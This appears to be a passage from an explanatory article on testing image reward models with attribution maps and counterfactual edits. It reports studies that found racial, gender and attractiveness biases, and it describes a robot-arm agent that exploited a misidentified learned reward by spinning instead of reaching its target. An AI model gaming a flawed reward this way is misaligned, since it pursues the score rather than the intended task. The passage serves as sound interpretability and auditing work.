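| Size of the gradient | 136 (27%) | 175 (35%) |
| Slope measured at r = 0.005 | 481 (97%) | 478 (96%) |

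The gradient did worse than guessing, which would get about half of the pairs right. Cases with larger gradients tended to show smaller changes. Each case appears in 31 of the 496 pairs, so the pairs are weaker evidence than 496 independent ones would be. Still, one would expect this pattern if the steepest slopes belong to fine ripples in the score, as in region d of the toy reward.

The gradient was much better at showing which way to move. A forward shift along the gradient raised the score in all 256 cases for each reward model. HPSv2.1's score, multiplied by 100, rose by about 1.54 on average, compared with 0.002 for a random shift of the same size. This helps to explain why training through reward gradients works even though their sizes are poor predictors, since training needs a direction and its step size can be tuned separately.

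A raw gradient map ranks pixels by the size of their derivatives. The result from Yan and colleagues gives a reason to check these rankings by hiding or changing the top regions. It doesn't show that the rankings are wrong, because the study compared different unfinished images, not different pixels in one image. A developer could easily adapt the study's test by changing each region of a finished image by a small, fixed amount and checking whether the regions with the largest gradients change the score most.

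The gradients were also specific to each reward model. HPSv2.1 and PickScore scores each rose more along their own model's gradient than along the other's. A map made from one preference model is therefore an unreliable substitute for a map of another, even when both are fine-tuned from CLIP on similar comparisons.

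## How can a highlighted region be tested as the cause of a score?

An attribution map shows which parts of an image a score depends on, but not which properties of those parts matter. If the map of a portrait marks the face, the score may depend on the face's expression, skin tone, sharpness or size, which all involve the same pixels. To tell these apart, a developer can make counterfactual images, which are versions of the picture with one property changed, and check whether the score changes.

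### From a map to an experiment

Suppose a map marks the face in several smiling portraits. A test could go as follows:

1. State a hypothesis that could turn out to be wrong, such as "the model gives higher scores to smiling faces".
2. Change that property alone, for example by using an image editor to replace the smile with a neutral expression.
3. Hold everything else fixed, including the prompt, the lighting and the size of the face.
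4. Score many pairs, because a single pair may reflect a quirk of one picture.
5. Make control edits that change about as many pixels by about as much somewhere else, such as on the wall behind the person.

Write Iₖ′ for picture k with a neutral expression and Iₖ″ for the same picture with an altered wall. The effect of the smile is the drop caused by removing it minus the drop caused by the control edit. The original picture's score cancels, which leaves

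effect = (1/n) Σₖ [R(Iₖ″, pₖ) − R(Iₖ′, pₖ)]

If removing the smile lowers the score by 0.3 on average and altering the wall lowers it by 0.1, the smile accounts for about 0.2. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a lead of 0.2 means 55% of people would prefer the smiling version. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, 100 pictures give a standard error of 0.05. The wall is a lenient control because damage to a face is more noticeable than damage to a wall. An equally large edit to the hair or forehead would be a stricter control.

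### The gridworld reward

Michaud and colleagues guessed from gradient maps that their reward model returned 0 if a goal was visible after the move and 1 otherwise. They tested this guess with hand-made frames.

| Hand-made frames | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | About 1 |
| Two goals, agent reaches one | 1 | About 0 |
| Many goals, agent reaches one | 1 | Large negative number |

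The first two results fit the guess, but the third doesn't, because the guess predicts 0 no matter how many goals are visible. Michaud and colleagues concluded that the model subtracts reward when goals are visible, rather than adding reward when no goals are visible. They recommend using maps to find hypotheses and counterfactuals to test them, although counterfactuals take longer to make.

Some benchmarks change the misleading cue between training and testing. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces six gridworld tasks with such cues. In one, the agent has to pick up a key. During training, most keys are yellow and most other objects are not, but at test time any object can have any colour. Comparing the rewards for picking up a blue key and a yellow ball can show whether the reward depends on shape or colour,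 which a map that highlights the yellow key can't show.

### Testing claims about game agents

Researchers often don't test their explanations experimentally. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how papers on game-playing agents used saliency (attribution) maps, and found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some claims were untestable, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

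They then tested three explanations themselves, using gradient, blurring and object-hiding maps. These maps explained the agents' choices rather than a reward model's score, but the reasoning from map to explanation is the same. They used versions of Atari games in which a program can move any object and redraw the screen, so the altered frames look normal, unlike blurred or masked ones.

The first explanation was that an agent playing Breakout had learned to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks. The map strongly highlighted the tunnel. If the explanation were right, the highlight should have followed the tunnel when the bricks moved sideways. Instead, it became weaker when they moved left and stronger when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well didn't restore the pattern. The highlight therefore depended on the tunnel's position as well as its presence.

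The second test used Amidar, a maze game in which the maps often marked the displayed score as strongly as the player. Atrey and colleagues changed the display in four ways, by resetting it to 0 every few steps, showing random numbers, freezing it, and counting down from 3,000. All four changed how many points the agent earned over time, usually because it died early, so the display affected its play. But the map's values for the display hardly changed. The correlations between the change in points and the change in the map ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant. The map had correctly marked something the agent used, but it didn't show which changes would hurt the agent's play.

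The third explanation was that enemies in Amidar stand out more on the saliency map when they are close, because the agent has learned to avoid them. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, one of the five enemies showed a significant correlation of −0.275 between its distance and its value on the map. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, that correlation shrank to −0.028, and the correlations for all five were within 0.07 of zero. Something other than distance must have produced the earlier correlation. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but can't explain it on their own.

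### Matched images of people

In April 2026, Abdel Magid and colleagues applied counterfactual testing to reward models for image generation. They used three collections of matched images in which people differ mainly in perceived race or gender. One contains only faces, and the other two also show jobs and surroundings. For each reward model, collection and prompt, they fitted a regression to the scores:

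s ≈ β₀ + β₁ρ + β₂γ + β₃(ρ × γ)

Here ρ stands for race and γ for gender. The coefficient β₂ measures the gap in scores between images of women and men, and β₃ measures how that gap varies with race. The scores were first rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, so a β₂ of 0.5 means a gap of half a standard deviation. If the scores depended only on image quality, these coefficients should be close to zero.

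The gender gaps were largest for prompts that named an occupation, which made up an average of 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gaps. The models tended to give higher scores to the gender that holds most of the jobs in that occupation in the United States. The gaps were smaller in one collection that shows uniforms and workplaces, perhaps because those images contain other evidence of the job.

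The audit also found that, within each matched set, HPS (its name for HPSv2) and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest and Asian people lowest. This held even for negative prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person", so an association between White faces and flattering words can't explain it. PickScore showed a smaller difference in the same direction. An attribution map would probably mark the face in every image of a set, and a developer looking at one image at a time would have no reason to suspect a difference in scores.

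### Optimising the image against the reward

Abdel Magid and colleagues also used the reward's own gradient to choose the changes. They started from random noise that a generator turned into, for example, an Asian female doctor when the prompt was only "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". A noise-optimisation method called ReNO then adjusted the noise over 100 steps:

ε ← ε + η ∇[K(ε) + λR(G(ε, p), p)]

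G(ε, p) is the generated image, η sets the step size, K is a regularisation term on the noise, and λ sets the weight and direction of the reward. They labelled perceived race and gender before and after the procedure by using CLIP to compare each image with portraits of people who had reported their own race and gender. As a baseline, they also ran the procedure with a simple formula for fine detail, which involves no training data. The table shows the shares of images whose label changed, averaged over three generators.

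| Change in label | PickScore | ImageReward | HPS | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian to White | 30.6% | 83.7% | 93.2% | 15.0% |
| Black to White | 8.0% | 80.5% | 86.1% | 10.4% |
| Latino to White | 24.4% | 64.1% | 88.5% | 33.3% |
| White to any other | 21.6% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 9.7% |
| Female to male | 11.1% | 38.6% | 16.2% | 8.8% |
| Male to female | 11.9% | 9.6% | 12.6% | 3.1% |

The baseline matters most for PickScore. Averaged equally over the three non-White groups, 21% of its images changed to White, but the baseline reached 20%, so the 21% is weak evidence of bias. The averages for ImageReward and HPS were 76% and 89%. When Abdel Magid and colleagues minimised the reward instead, these two averages fell to 30% and 25%, as expected if the reward was driving the change.

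In a separate test with full-body images, optimising against PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier marked as sexual or otherwise unsafe by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, the largest increase of any reward model tested. The optimisation removed clothing from some of the women or gave them sexualised poses, though the prompts asked for neither.

These results reflect both the reward and the generator, because the gradient passes through both. If a generator draws White faces with fewer flaws, a reward that penalizes only flaws could also shift images toward White faces. The baseline doesn't rule this out, because it measures fine detail rather than flaws. The matched-image comparison avoids the problem because it doesn't steer a generator, and its results for HPS and ImageReward are in the same direction.

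### Which property of a face?

Perceived race and gender each involve many visual properties. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) tested narrower attributes. They used an editing model to change 40 labelled attributes, such as "pale skin" or "bushy eyebrows", one at a time in 100 portraits. Editing each attribute at four random strengths gave 16,000 images. They scored every image with the caption "a photo of a face" and correlated the strength of each edit with the score.

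The attribute "attractive" had the strongest correlation for HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS, another preference model (0.49). It ranked fourth for ImageReward (0.30). The attribute wasn't among the top five for plain CLIP, from which several of these models were fine-tuned, so the dependence probably comes from preference training.

Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that an edit meant to make a face more attractive may also make it younger, slimmer or sharper. They also tested HPSv3 on two collections of unedited photographs, and its score correlated at 0.35 with people's attractiveness labels in both. These photographs have no editing damage, but those of attractive people may also differ in make-up or lighting. The edited and unedited tests have different weaknesses, so their agreement is more convincing than either result alone.

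They also used ReNO with HPSv2.1 and the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". With the generator PixArt-α, 20 steps raised the average attractiveness from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, as estimated by a separate model. The reward rose too, from 0.284 to 0.348. A better match with the prompt can't explain the higher reward, because the images moved away from what the prompt asked for.

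### Properties without a location

Unlike a face, style, contrast and lighting are spread over the whole image, so an attribution map can hide them or make them look like something else.

Suppose a reward is the average brightness of N pixels. Its derivative is 1/N at every pixel, so the gradient map is flat. A plotting program that rescales each map to its own minimum and maximum would show nothing useful, even though brightness alone determines the score.

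Contrast is more misleading. Let the reward be the standard deviation s of the pixel values, with mean m. Then

∂R/∂Iᵢ = (Iᵢ − m) / (N · s)

The gradient is large wherever a pixel is much brighter or darker than average. In a picture of a sunset, the map would highlight the sun and the deepest shadows, and a viewer might conclude that the model rewards suns. Two edits to the picture can test whether it rewards the sun or contrast. One raises the contrast of the whole picture without changing its contents, and the other removes the sun and restores the original contrast elsewhere.

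*EditReward* (2025), which introduces a reward model for edited images, reports one such dependence. Its model sometimes gives inflated scores to pictures that are too bright or too saturated. The random colour shifts that Ban and colleagues used in training changed brightness, contrast and saturation. Applying the same three changes to finished images, one at a time, would show how sensitive their reward model still is to each. These edits take little compute because they need no generative model, and they don't alter the objects in the picture.

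### Named features instead of pixels

If each input already has a meaning, gradients can show what a reward model responds to as well as where. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) trained rewards on named quantities such as distances, speeds and joint forces. One task was to move a simulated robot arm to a target. The learned reward predicted 96.6% of held-out preferences correctly, but an agent trained on it folded its arm and spun, and reached the target only 10% of the time. An agent trained on the true reward reached it 83% of the time.

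The gradients showed why. The reward increased slightly with joint speed, and spinning made the joint speeds very large, so a small slope produced a high total. The reward also increased with one component of the gap between arm and target, when it should have decreased. Tien and colleagues then removed the irrelevant quantities, including the joint speeds, and retrained the reward, which greatly improved the agent. If the inputs had been pixels, the gradients would at best have highlighted the arm.

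### Side effects of editing

Counterfactual images can mislead when an edit unintentionally changes other relevant things. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention, as when a thick finger presses two keys. Software that removes a smile may also smooth the skin, and the matched images in the April 2026 audit sometimes differ in earrings, facial hair or background. Inpainting has the same weakness here as when it supplies a reference input.

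*RATE* (Reber, Richardson et al., 2024) proposes a way to correct for the side effects of rewriting when testing text reward models. A language model asked to change the sentiment of an answer often fixes its typos too, so comparing the original with the rewrite measures both effects together. RATE rewrites the answer a second time to restore the original sentiment, then compares the two rewrites. Both have their typos fixed, so that effect cancels. The paper's proof assumes that the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the reward separately from the property under test.

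The correction may not carry over to images, because damage from editing can build up. Suppose a smiling portrait scores 2, the smile is worth 0.3, and each pass through the editor costs 0.4:

- The original scores 2 and the version without the smile scores 1.3, so a single edit suggests that the smile is worth 0.7.
- If the second edit adds no further damage, the restored smile scores 1.6, and comparing the two edits gives the correct 0.3.
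- If the second edit costs another 0.4, the restored smile scores 1.2, and the smile appears to lower the score by 0.1.

Editing in both directions is a simpler safeguard. Adding a smile to a neutral portrait lowers its score from 1.7 to 1.6, an apparent effect of −0.1. The average of this and the 0.7 from removing a smile is 0.3, which is the smile's effect if both edits do the same damage.

### Hypotheses that no one thought of

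A counterfactual tests only the property that someone chose to change. A developer who edits expressions won't learn whether the reward model prefers warm light, and a set of 40 facial attributes doesn't cover hands or backgrounds. Attribution maps help by narrowing the search to a region, but not when the property is spread over the whole picture.

Optimising an image against the reward depends less on the developer's imagination, because the gradient can produce changes that no one proposed. *Training-Free Reward-Guided Image Editing via Trajectory Optimal Control* (2025) describes a way to raise an existing picture's ImageReward score while keeping it close to the original. The result usually differs from the original in several ways at once, so someone still has to identify the differences and test each one with a separate edit.
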